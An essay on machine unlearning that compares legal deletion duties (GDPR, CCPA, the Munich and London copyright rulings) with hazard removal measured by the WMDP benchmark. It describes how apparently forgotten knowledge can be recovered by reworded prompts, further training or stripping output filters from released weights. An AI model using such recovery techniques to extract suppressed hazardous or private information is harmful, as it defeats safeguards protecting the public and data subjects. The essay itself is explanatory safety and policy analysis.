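# Can one unlearning method serve both legal compliance and hazard removal?

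## What is machine unlearning, and who asks for it?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained model lose, or stop showing, something it learned. People whose personal data was used to train a model want it removed, and privacy law in Europe and elsewhere gives them some backing. Authors, newspapers and musicians want the same for their works. AI safety researchers want models to lose knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. These motives recur across surveys of the field, according to *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025).

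People who invoke privacy law can usually identify the data they want a model to unlearn, such as particular emails or a photograph. Safety researchers want to remove an ability, and nobody has a list of the texts from which the model acquired it. Researchers call both tasks unlearning, but the same method may not work for both.

### How a language model holds information

A language model is a very long formula whose behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the formula a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Only the parameters are kept in the finished model. A sentence about one person has shifted many of those numbers by a tiny amount, and millions of other sentences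 have shifted the same numbers since.

Models do store some text almost as a copy and can recite certain passages verbatim. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store. They trained hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and separated what each retained about its specific dataset from what it had learned about the process behind the data. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. An earlier estimate, cited in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), was about 2 bits, from models that learned made-up biographies. If the higher figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, whereas a trillion words of training text fill several terabytes. The model therefore cannot store most of the text word for word, and it mostly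 keeps patterns that many texts share.

This makes deletion awkward. A database row can be removed without changing the other rows, but nothing in a model's parameters corresponds to a row. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of the fact that Biden was president of the United States, which appeared in news articles, books, text messages and blog posts, including his own, so it is unclear which of these to delete. Inc. Russia, citing work by Anthropic researchers, reports that a single fact usually involves many artificial neurons that also process other things, so removing it from the model can damage unrelated abilities.

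Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers can't treat a model as a database, but they can treat its training data as one, removing the unwanted items and training a new model from scratch. This is the one clean solution, but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models, and thousands of people might each request a deletion. A developer could batch the requests and honour them at the next scheduled retraining, which Liu thinks lawmakers might reasonably mandate. Most research on unlearning looks for a cheaper method.

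### Forget set, retained data, retrained reference

Suppose a model learns to recognise shapes from a collection of drawings with many circles and only a few stars. Someone then asks for three drawings back, two circles and a star. Those three are the forget set, and the rest of the collection is the retained data. A new model trained only on the retained data is the retrained reference, the model that would have existed if the three drawings had never been included.

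Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use this example in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. The retrained reference model still recognises the two deleted circles because it learned about circles from all the others, but it fails on the deleted star because few other stars remain to learn from. So a method that deletes the three drawings perfectly should leave the model able to name those circles. If the model fails on them, the method has removed too much.

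Someone who wants the model not to know what a circle is needs a different result. The relevant data are then every circle in the collection, and the two drawings in the forget set are only a sample. These two jobs are called example-level deletion and capability removal. Example-level deletion removes only the influence of particular training examples. Capability removal takes away an ability or body of knowledge, including whatever came from examples nobody has listed.

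Researchers have not agreed on terminology. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained reference as the standard of comparison, and to find other terms for the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, calling deletion "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Both teams are responding to the same confusion, since a reader who sees only "unlearning" in an abstract cannot tell which job the method does. It is therefore safest to keep "unlearning" as the umbrella term.

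### Removal and suppression

Deletion and capability removal both concern what a model contains, but much of what is called unlearning concerns only its outputs. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of data on the parameters, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely whether or not the parameters still encode the information.

Suppression methods take several forms. Yoon and colleagues describe some that lower the probability a model assigns to unwanted text, some that scramble its internal signals so that it gives confused answers on a topic, and some that overwrite one fact with another or train the model to reply that it does not know. Others leave the parameters alone and put a filter around the model. Sorting these methods by whether they change the parameters would be a mistake, because all but the filters do, yet none in general guarantees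 a model that matches the retrained reference. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) also note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a change to the parameters does not by itself establish that anything has been removed.

Removal and suppression can each succeed without the other. Bogen and colleagues illustrate removal without suppression with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. The training data included no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs in which the character appears, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces something very like him. This amounts to a perfect deletion of the unlicensed images, but a rights-holder might not be able to tell from the output that they had been left out.

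Suppression without removal is more common. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study which found that models that seemed to have forgotten something under standard tests could look quite different when researchers reworded the questions and prompted strategically. Companies also rely on suppression. People can ask OpenAI to take personal details out of ChatGPT's answers, but a reputation adviser, writing in the Society for Computers & Law's *When a Client Asks You to Correct What AI Says About Them*, describes the process as suppression that leaves the underlying material uncorrected.

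A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole must keep the information that someone wanted removed. That may be acceptable to a person who objects only to seeing the output, but it doesn't help a person who objects that the company never had permission to train on the data.

### From search results to bioweapons

Researchers studied machine unlearning before it had that name. In 2001, Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio studied how to remove a training example from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, and called it decremental learning. The word "unlearning" in this sense dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, called for computer systems that could forget a piece of data and everything computed from it.

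They gave three reasons: privacy, security and usability. An attacker can make a spam or malware detector miss its targets by slipping doctored samples into its training data, and the operator then needs to remove them. The usability problem had affected a member of their laboratory, who lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. News about the show kept arriving on his phone after he had deleted the search.

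They rewrote a learning algorithm so that it depends on the training data only through a small number of sums. The simplest case is a model that predicts an average. If it stores the total and the count, it can forget an example by subtracting it from the total, reducing the count by one and dividing again. The result is exactly what the model would have been without that example. The technique also worked on several real systems. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took more than a day, while the update took less than a second. The technique doesn't work for large neural networks, because the change each example makes to the parameters depends on their current values, which all the earlier examples have shaped, so there is no fixed term to subtract afterwards.

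Privacy soon became the main motive for unlearning. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and Google had removed 171,183 links by that October. It had received more than a quarter of a million requests by July 2015, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, includes a right to erasure. Many machine learning researchers took that right to cover trained models as well as stored data, though lawyers still dispute this reading. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) credits a legal provision with creating the field, which leaves out Cao and Yang's other two reasons but fairly describes the aim of most early work. The original right to be forgotten was what machine learning researchers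 would call suppression, because the page itself stayed online when Google delisted a link.

Copyright became a reason for unlearning with the arrival of generative models, which could reproduce protected text or imitate a protected character. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget Harry Potter. According to Liu, they had GPT-4 write plausible alternative continuations of passages from the books, in which Harry might study baking, for example, and trained the model on those. By August 2026, Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, was writing for working musicians who wanted to know whether AI firms could do what they claimed with songs already in a model.

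Hazardous knowledge became a target for unlearning around 2024, when researchers released WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, along with a method for lowering a model's score on it. In May of that year, the scientific report for the AI summit in Seoul listed unlearning as a way to remove capabilities that could help malicious users make explosives or bioweapons. Security was also one of Cao and Yang's motives, but they were concerned with attackers who put bad data into a system, which the operator wanted to remove after finding it. Safety researchers are concerned with attackers who try to extract hazardous knowledge from a model and will keep trying after the unlearning is done.

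### What "one method" could mean

Most optimisation-based unlearning methods for language models start from the trained model and adjust its parameters to make one score as low as possible. In Xu and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the score is

J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γ Ω.

L_f is low when the model does badly on what it should forget, or passes another test of forgetting chosen by the designer. L_r is the model's error on the retained data, and Ω grows as the parameters drift from their original values. The weights λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts.

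On the strictest reading, one method means the same algorithm with the same settings, including the same L_f and the same weights, whether the forget set holds one person's emails or virology papers. Few researchers defend this outright, though the shared name encourages people to assume it. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) comes fairly close, applying the same three algorithms to hazardous knowledge in biosecurity and cybersecurity and to the Harry Potter novels, in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But it chose the settings by grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the ones that score best, so the results are more relevant to whether different tasks can share algorithms than to whether they can also share settings.

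On the looser reading, "one method" means a shared toolkit. The privacy team and the safety team use the same software, the same families of methods and some of the same tests, but each configures them for its own purpose. The privacy team might choose an L_f that pulls the model towards the retrained reference, while the safety team might choose one that disrupts how the model internally processes a whole subject. This reading becomes trivial if the toolkit is defined too broadly, since all of these teams already use gradient descent. It is interesting only if sharing tools saves real work, or if lessons from one team's work also hold for the other's.

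"One method" can also mean a single guarantee that a regulator and a safety evaluator would both accept. Liu's division of the motives for unlearning suggests why this may be hard. He separates access revocation, where someone wants private or copyrighted data removed and may need proof of its removal, from model correction, where the developer wants to fix something undesirable and doesn't need a formal guarantee. Cao and Yang's sums provide the proof needed for access revocation, because anyone who follows the arithmetic can see that the deleted example no longer contributes. Researchers call unlearning exact when the result has the same distribution as retraining without the example, and certified when they can only put a mathematical bound on the difference. Neither is usually available for large language models, so people rely on tests. A privacy auditor might use membership inference,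 which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. A safety evaluator would rather run a recovery test, which tries to bring the knowledge back through clever prompting, further training or changes to the model's internals. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that a model can pass the privacy auditor's test on every example in the forget set and still have the dangerous knowledge, which it learned from other examples.

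Whether one algorithm can serve both purposes is a separate question from whether one guarantee can. A company could use two unrelated procedures and meet the same standard of evidence with both, or use one procedure for both purposes and need to show the regulator and the safety evaluator different evidence.

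## What does the law require when a model has learned from data it should not keep?

If someone asks an AI company to delete everything it holds about her, the company probably still has its training documents, and an engineer can search them for her name. The model may also hold information about her. Few lawyers doubt that a deletion right covers the documents, but they disagree about whether it covers the model, and the legal case for example-level deletion depends largely on that question.

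### A request under Article 17

In the EU she would rely on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure. She can use it if the company no longer needs her data, if she has withdrawn her consent, or if the company never had a lawful basis for using the data. She can also use it if she objects to how the company uses the data, unless the company has overriding grounds to continue.

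For AI training, objecting is the most likely route, because developers seldom ask the people in their data for consent. Private companies that scrape the web often rely on "legitimate interest" instead, according to *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. A company can use this legal basis only if it has a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and the person's own interests do not outweigh it.

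Under Article 17's exceptions, a company may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation, public health or a legal claim. It may also keep data for archiving, research or statistics if erasure would seriously impair the work. None of the exceptions applies just because deletion is expensive. Cost matters under Article 17 only when a company has published the data and must take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies.

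Under Article 12, the company must act without undue delay and tell her within a month what it has done. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the company has received many. It can't normally charge her. The GDPR has no technical test of deletion, but companies must be able to demonstrate that they complied. This is fairly easy for the training files, since the company can log the search, the documents it removed and the date.

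### Is her data in the model?

Ireland's regulator put this question to the EDPB, which answered with Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The EDPB (2024) wrote that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous, and regulators have to decide case by case whether it is.

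A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. This has to hold for every person whose data went into the training, so deleting one person's data doesn't make a model anonymous. Regulators should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. They may accept a lower level of testing for a model that only employees can reach than for one that anybody can use.

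The EDPB also listed evidence that regulators might examine. Some of it concerns how the company built the model, such as which sources it excluded and whether it used differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any one person's data affects the result. Other evidence comes from attacks on the finished model, such as membership inference or attempts to make it reproduce its training data. The EDPB warned that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If a company can't document its claim of anonymity well enough for the regulator to confirm it, the regulator can conclude that the company has failed its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

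Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores no personal data, only statistical relations between fragments of words. On this view, people have rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, so a company could answer the woman's request by removing her data from its files and filtering the system's outputs. The EDPB rejected the general claim five months later but left companies free to show that a particular model is anonymous.

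Its opinion guides regulators but does not settle the law. Bogen and colleagues describe the application of Article 17 to trained models as "still very much up for debate". *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) treats it as an open question whether a developer who has repaired an unlawful dataset must also remove its effect from models already trained on it.

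### Does that amount to example-level deletion?

The EDPB's test depends on what someone could extract from the model, rather than on which examples were used to train it. Much of the technical literature instead assumes that the legal standard is a model retrained without the data.

Suppose the woman's phone number appears on her own website, in a neighbour's newsletter and on an old membership list. She asks the company to delete her website's data, and the company produces a model identical to one trained without the website. That model may still give out her number, which it learned from the newsletter and the list. Article 17 covers her personal data wherever the company found them, so the company has deleted too little.

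Now suppose her website contained only recipes and her name. Training on her pages changed a great many parameters slightly, and the company did not reverse this, but nobody can get any information about her from the model. The model may therefore contain no personal data about her to erase, even though her pages still influence it. Undoing the influence of every recipe would be expensive for the company and would give her nothing that the EDPB's test protects.

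In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) make a related complaint based on privacy law, arguing that even a model statistically indistinguishable from the retrained reference may keep patterns that shape what it generates about a person or help someone identify her. They see the law's purpose as giving a person control over how others represent and remember her, and they doubt that matching a retrained model is enough to achieve that.

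Example-level deletion fits well when a record's presence in the training data is itself sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a particular disease, anyone who can tell that a record was in the training data learns that the patient had the disease. The EDPB includes this attack, called membership inference, among those that companies should test against. In such cases, the individual record's influence has to become undetectable.

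Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI* that the EDPB has published draft guidelines on anonymisation, intended to replace the 2014 opinion on which Opinion 28/2024 relied, and that the consultation runs until 30 October 2026. The draft takes account of a September 2025 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice held that the same coded records can be personal data for one party and not for another, depending on who can identify the people in them. If regulators apply this reasoning to models, a firm that has only downloaded a model might have fewer legal obligations than the developer who still has the training files.

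### Google and the index

The Court of Justice had faced a similar problem with search engines. Four people in France had asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. The linked pages discussed matters such as religion and criminal proceedings. The GDPR and the law before it generally prohibit using such sensitive data without special grounds. Read literally, that prohibition would make search engines unlawful, because they index pages about people's beliefs and illnesses without asking them.

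In its 2019 judgment, *GC and Others*, the Court held that the prohibition applies to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the duty begins when a person asks for a link to be removed. Google must then weigh her rights against the public's interest in finding the page through her name, and remove the link if her rights prevail. The page stays online and in Google's index, where a search for other words can still find it, as the EDPB later confirmed in its guidelines on search engines. Google therefore met an erasure request by no longer showing the information in searches for the person's name, while continuing to hold it.

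An AI company could argue that it deserves the same treatment, because it also collects enormous numbers of pages without knowing who is in them and answers questions about people by name. But Google's responsibility in the case came from linking to a page that somebody else had published and could still take down, whereas a model's developer made the object that holds the data. If the developer has released the parameters for download, it also can't do the equivalent of removing a link, because it no longer controls the copies.

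In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB moved cautiously towards the analogy. It wrote that the 2019 ruling can be relevant when a company that scrapes training data picks up sensitive data incidentally, provided that the company takes measures to prevent both the collection and the dissemination of such data. This is considerably softer than Opinion 28/2024, in which the EDPB pointed to a 2023 ruling that a dataset collected in bulk is off limits if even one item in it is sensitive and no exemption applies. That rule would catch almost any large scrape of the web. The new guidance covers whether the collection was lawful but doesn't address how a company should answer a later request for erasure.

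The European Commission has proposed going further in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in November 2025. One provision covers sensitive data that remains in a training set or a model despite efforts to keep it out. As first published, it would require a company that finds such data to remove it or, if removal would take disproportionate effort, to keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would make suppression a lawful substitute for deletion, at least for sensitive data that the company had tried to avoid. EU institutions were still negotiating the package when the anonymisation consultation opened, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks*.

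### California's 45 days

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers a right to deletion (Civil Code section 1798.105). A business must comply within 45 days of receiving a request it can verify, and it can extend this once by another 45 days if it tells the consumer (section 1798.130).

The right is narrower than the one in Article 17. It covers only personal information that the business collected from the consumer, and the statute also excludes much publicly available information. Someone who typed her medical history into a chatbot can therefore ask the company to delete it, but someone whose blog the company scraped has a much weaker claim. A business can also refuse a request if it needs the data to complete a transaction, keep its systems secure or comply with the law, or for some internal uses that the consumer would reasonably expect.

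The state's regulations let a business comply by erasing the information, removing whatever links it to the person, or merging it into aggregate figures. The business must keep a record of each request and its response for two years. Like the European rules, the regulations contain no technical test that would apply to a model.

California lawmakers have answered a question that Europeans are still debating, which is whether a model can itself hold personal information. Under Assembly Bill 1008, an amendment passed in 2024, personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The legal test is therefore whether the system can output the information. A company could argue that a system with a good enough filter is no longer capable of doing so. A regulator could reply that the system is still capable if the filter can fail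 even once.

### Orders to destroy whole models

Regulators can also order the deletion of unlawfully processed data without waiting for a request, though this may be technically complex for AI models, according to *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*. After Opinion 28/2024, the available measures include a fine, a temporary limit on using the data, erasure of some or all of the dataset and erasure of the model itself, according to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024). An authority should weigh the risk to people and the gravity of the breach against what is technically and financially feasible, including whether the company could retrain. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* also lists an order to retrain the model as a possible measure.

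In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. It also had 90 days to delete any models developed with users' biometric data and confirm this to the Commission. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built with data that its diet app for children had collected without parental consent, and pay a $1.5 million penalty. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, since the company gives up a product it built with data it had no right to use.

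A company can prove it has complied with such an order more easily than it can prove that one person's data has gone, because no model is left to examine. But deleting the model would be far out of proportion to most individual requests. Bogen and colleagues say that erasing a whole model to satisfy one person is an extreme and over-broad reading of Article 17, since thousands of other people's data also shaped the model. Hutson and colleagues propose scaling the remedy to the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser breaches and destruction of the model for serious ones. Unlearning would then give regulators an option between a fine, which leaves the model unchanged, and an order to destroy it.

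Deletion can also help a company lawfully use a model it trained unlawfully. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that, under Opinion 28/2024, the original breach should not make later use unlawful if the company first makes the model truly anonymous. The regulator can still punish the company for the training.

### Nine songs and a photo library

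Copyright owners have to show that someone copied a protected work, whether or not the model contains personal data. In November 2025, two courts considered whether a trained model is or contains such a copy.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued two companies in the OpenAI group because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim when given simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns learned from the training data, not specific texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

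On 11 November the Munich Regional Court sided with GEMA against OpenAI on almost everything. It compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the models had memorised them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics recited in the answers were reproductions under copyright law. German law allows people to copy works in order to mine text for patterns, but the court held that this covers assembling the training data and not lyrics that remain in the finished model.

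In the London case, decided a week earlier, Getty Images said that Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. This left a narrower claim of secondary infringement, which covers bringing an infringing copy into the country or distributing it there. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible like a model can count as an "article" under the law, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*, she found that training had altered the model's weights, but that the weights had never stored the visual information in the photographs.

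The different facts of the two cases make the rulings easier to reconcile than commentators often suggest, though the outcomes were opposite. The model in the Munich case could reproduce the disputed works, while the London judge found that the model there had only learned from them. If both rulings survive, a developer would be liable for the works its model has memorised but not for the far larger number that only helped to train it. The developer would then need to find the memorised works, which it could do by prompting the model for them, much as GEMA did.

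The Munich order also goes further than a ban on recitation. The court told OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It recognised that removing works from a trained model is difficult, but put the burden on the provider. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests complying through a mix of output filters, licences and retraining for future versions. A filter would stop the recitation but leave the lyrics in the model, so only a licence, retraining or moving the servers out of Germany seems to deal with the storage. Deleting a single web page wouldn't help much either, since popular lyrics appear on many pages and the target, as with the woman's phone number, is the work in all its copies.

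Both cases are under appeal. The Munich Higher Regional Court, which is hearing GEMA's case, could refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain a copy of anything, as Tobitt (2025) reports. If it wins on that argument, the fault would lie in how Stability made the model, and later edits to the parameters probably could not fix it. The consequences might still be limited. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe.

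### What a compliance team would want from a method

These duties differ in scope, but a company that has to meet them repeatedly will want an unlearning method that can act on a target somebody has named. A claimant has to identify herself and the data or work she is complaining about, such as GEMA's nine songs, and a court has to make its order specific enough to enforce. Some legal duties lack a named target, including the duty in the EU's AI Act to mitigate systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Marino and colleagues note that an early draft of the accompanying code of practice counted chemical and biological threats among those risks. For such threats, no claimant can give the developer a list of the passages responsible.

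The company will also want a record of when each request arrived, what it found, what it changed and which tests it ran, in case a regulator asks a year later. This is why Hutson and colleagues recommend reserving exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests. They recommend filters for everyday safety. Exact and certified unlearning are rarely an option for large language models, so the record may consist of a description of the procedure and some test results. It is hard to say how much such evidence can prove.

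Damage to the rest of the model has legal as well as commercial consequences, because customers have paid for a working product and other people's data are still inside it. Marino and colleagues describe an "onion effect", in which removing some examples can expose others that had been better hidden, and a "Streisand effect", in which a model forgets an example so thoroughly that its odd behaviour reveals that the example was in the training data. A company could therefore comply with one person's request in a way that harms her privacy or somebody else's.

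Each request has to cost very little to handle, because the person asking doesn't pay and a company may receive a great many, as Google did after the 2014 judgment on search results. Liu's suggestion of saving requests for the next scheduled retraining would fit the European timetable only if the company retrained at least every three months, and it would have to justify the two-month extension. A method that takes a day of computing and an engineer's attention might be tolerable for a court order about nine songs, but not for thousands of requests a week.

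The law also requires some protection against attempts to recover the data, but only against means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A regulator can take into account that people will put less effort into recovering a stranger's old address than a celebrity's medical file.

### Where suppression would be enough

Suppression is most likely to satisfy the law when the wrong is showing the information and the company controls every way of reaching it. This applies to the woman who objects only to what a chatbot tells strangers about her, if the model runs on the company's own servers. The ruling on Google supports blocking her name as a remedy, as would the Hamburg authority's view. A company could also settle a copyright claim about outputs this way. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty said it dropped its claim over generated images because Stability had agreed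 to block the prompts in question. The article's author doubts that this was the main reason, since blocking a few prompts wasn't much of a victory.

If a company releases a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can remove the output filter. When regulators assess whether a model is anonymous, the EDPB expects them to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. In its view, measures that act only on outputs reduce the risk from queries but may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. A company that releases its parameters therefore has a stronger reason to change them first, because it can't correct the copies afterwards.

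Suppression is also not enough when the law forbids holding the material at all. The Munich court's finding about stored lyrics is one example, and a regulator's order to erase unlawfully collected data could be another. Bogen and colleagues single out child sexual abuse material as an area where removal may be necessary. Even there, they don't think removal is sufficient, because a model trained without any such images might still be able to generate them.

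## What has to go for a model to become less dangerous?

People who make deletion requests name a person or a work. Safety researchers start with something they don't want a model to help people do, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network, and they don't mind which documents the model learned to help from.

### Drawing the boundary

Someone has to decide which knowledge counts as dangerous. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, sorted knowledge of biology and computer security into three levels. A model should keep the general level, which includes the fact that ransomware is a kind of malware. The top level contains hazards such as instructions for making smallpox. The middle level covers expert specialities such as virology and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code), which professionals use every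 day and an attacker would also need. The researchers targeted the middle level because they expected that a model without it couldn't help much with the top one. A public test of the top level would also have given attackers the most dangerous material.

The WMDP Benchmark reflects several decisions that could have gone the other way. The researchers mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, so that nobody would unlearn it. They included research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, because they thought the general public would gain little from easy access to it. They acknowledged its benefits for gene therapy, and a gene-therapy company might disagree with the decision to include it. They wrote chemistry questions but did not try to make a model unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the damage.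 Deciding what to remove is a policy choice, because measurements of the model cannot settle these questions.

Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw the boundary between dangerous and harmless data well. Some data are dangerous in themselves, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, and a developer can search for them. But a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that knew no high-school chemistry. The danger also depends on the user, because an otherwise harmless detail about a single reaction may be all that's missing for someone who has the rest of a recipe.

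### Finding the examples

Even if people agree on the boundary, nobody knows which training examples give a model the ability. For biology, Li and colleagues built their forget set from the PubMed papers they had used to write their test questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for phrases such as "binary exploitation", had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive detail, and kept those that scored at least 9. Both sets are sensible samples of their subjects, but they don't show which examples any particular model learned from.

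*SHRED* (2026) searched the forget set for the longer words in each correct test answer to check how well the set covers the test. At least one of these words appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences of vocabulary. *SHRED* concludes that a substantial share of the questions depends on knowledge from outside the forget set. The check is crude because it misses passages that explain the same idea in different words and can't match an answer made up entirely of short words. Coverage in cybersecurity could therefore be better than 46.1%, though it is probably not complete.

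Some tests of unlearning first teach a model invented facts, so researchers know exactly which documents to remove. WMDP instead tests what a model picked up in ordinary training. *ICCU* (2026) notes that this hazardous knowledge overlaps substantially with the pretraining data, so researchers can apply unlearning directly to an off-the-shelf model. The complete set of training examples that teach the unwanted ability is then scattered through a collection that outsiders usually can't inspect.

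### How the WMDP test works

The published version of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The first release had 4,157, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

Academics and consultants wrote the questions by imagining an attack and asking what the attacker would need to know at each stage. In biology, the stages run from choosing an agent through designing, building and testing it. In chemistry, they run from buying materials to deploying a weapon. In cybersecurity, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after the break-in. Many of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, because this is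 often the hardest stage, and much less skilled people can use an exploit once someone has packaged it.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team removed the questions that experts flagged as sensitive and had lawyers review the rest against US export controls. The remaining questions cover precursors, neighbours or components of dangerous knowledge, which is why the benchmark's name includes the word "proxy".

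### What a fall in the score shows

Each question has four options, so guessing should give a score of about 25%. In the first release, Li and colleagues tested an unlearning method called CUT on two models. CUT compares a model's internal signals when a prompt calls it a novice in a subject with those when a prompt calls it an expert. It then trains the model to shift its signals on hazardous text in the novice direction and to keep its signals on Wikipedia text steady. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after CUT, including on some subjects from MMLU, a general test of 57 academic and professional subjects.

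| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

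Li and colleagues treat a low WMDP score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a working plan. To test whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive ones, they used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that unlearning affected more than the published questions, but the test covered only biology questions in the same format.

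The multiple-choice format makes the scores hard to interpret. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models saw the answer options without the questions, and all three still picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. A model that knew no dangerous biology but could still pick those answers and guessed the rest would score about 49%. The unlearned models scored around 30%. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different versions of the test and some models may have spotted the right option by knowing some biology. Still, it suggests that the unlearning method did more than remove knowledge, and may have disrupted how the models handle the subject.

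The published WMDP paper replaced CUT with a later version of the method, RMU, which pushes the model's internal signals on hazardous text towards random noise. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which found that much of RMU's effect comes from the noise it injects when it detects a hazardous context, rather than from removing the knowledge. Li and colleagues had some evidence that CUT did remove knowledge, since simple classifiers trained on the CUT model's internal signals picked out the right answers barely better than chance.

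A low score also doesn't show what a model can do with information the user supplies. Someone can paste a technical paper into the prompt and ask for an explanation, and Bogen and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice test doesn't cover this kind of open-ended reasoning.

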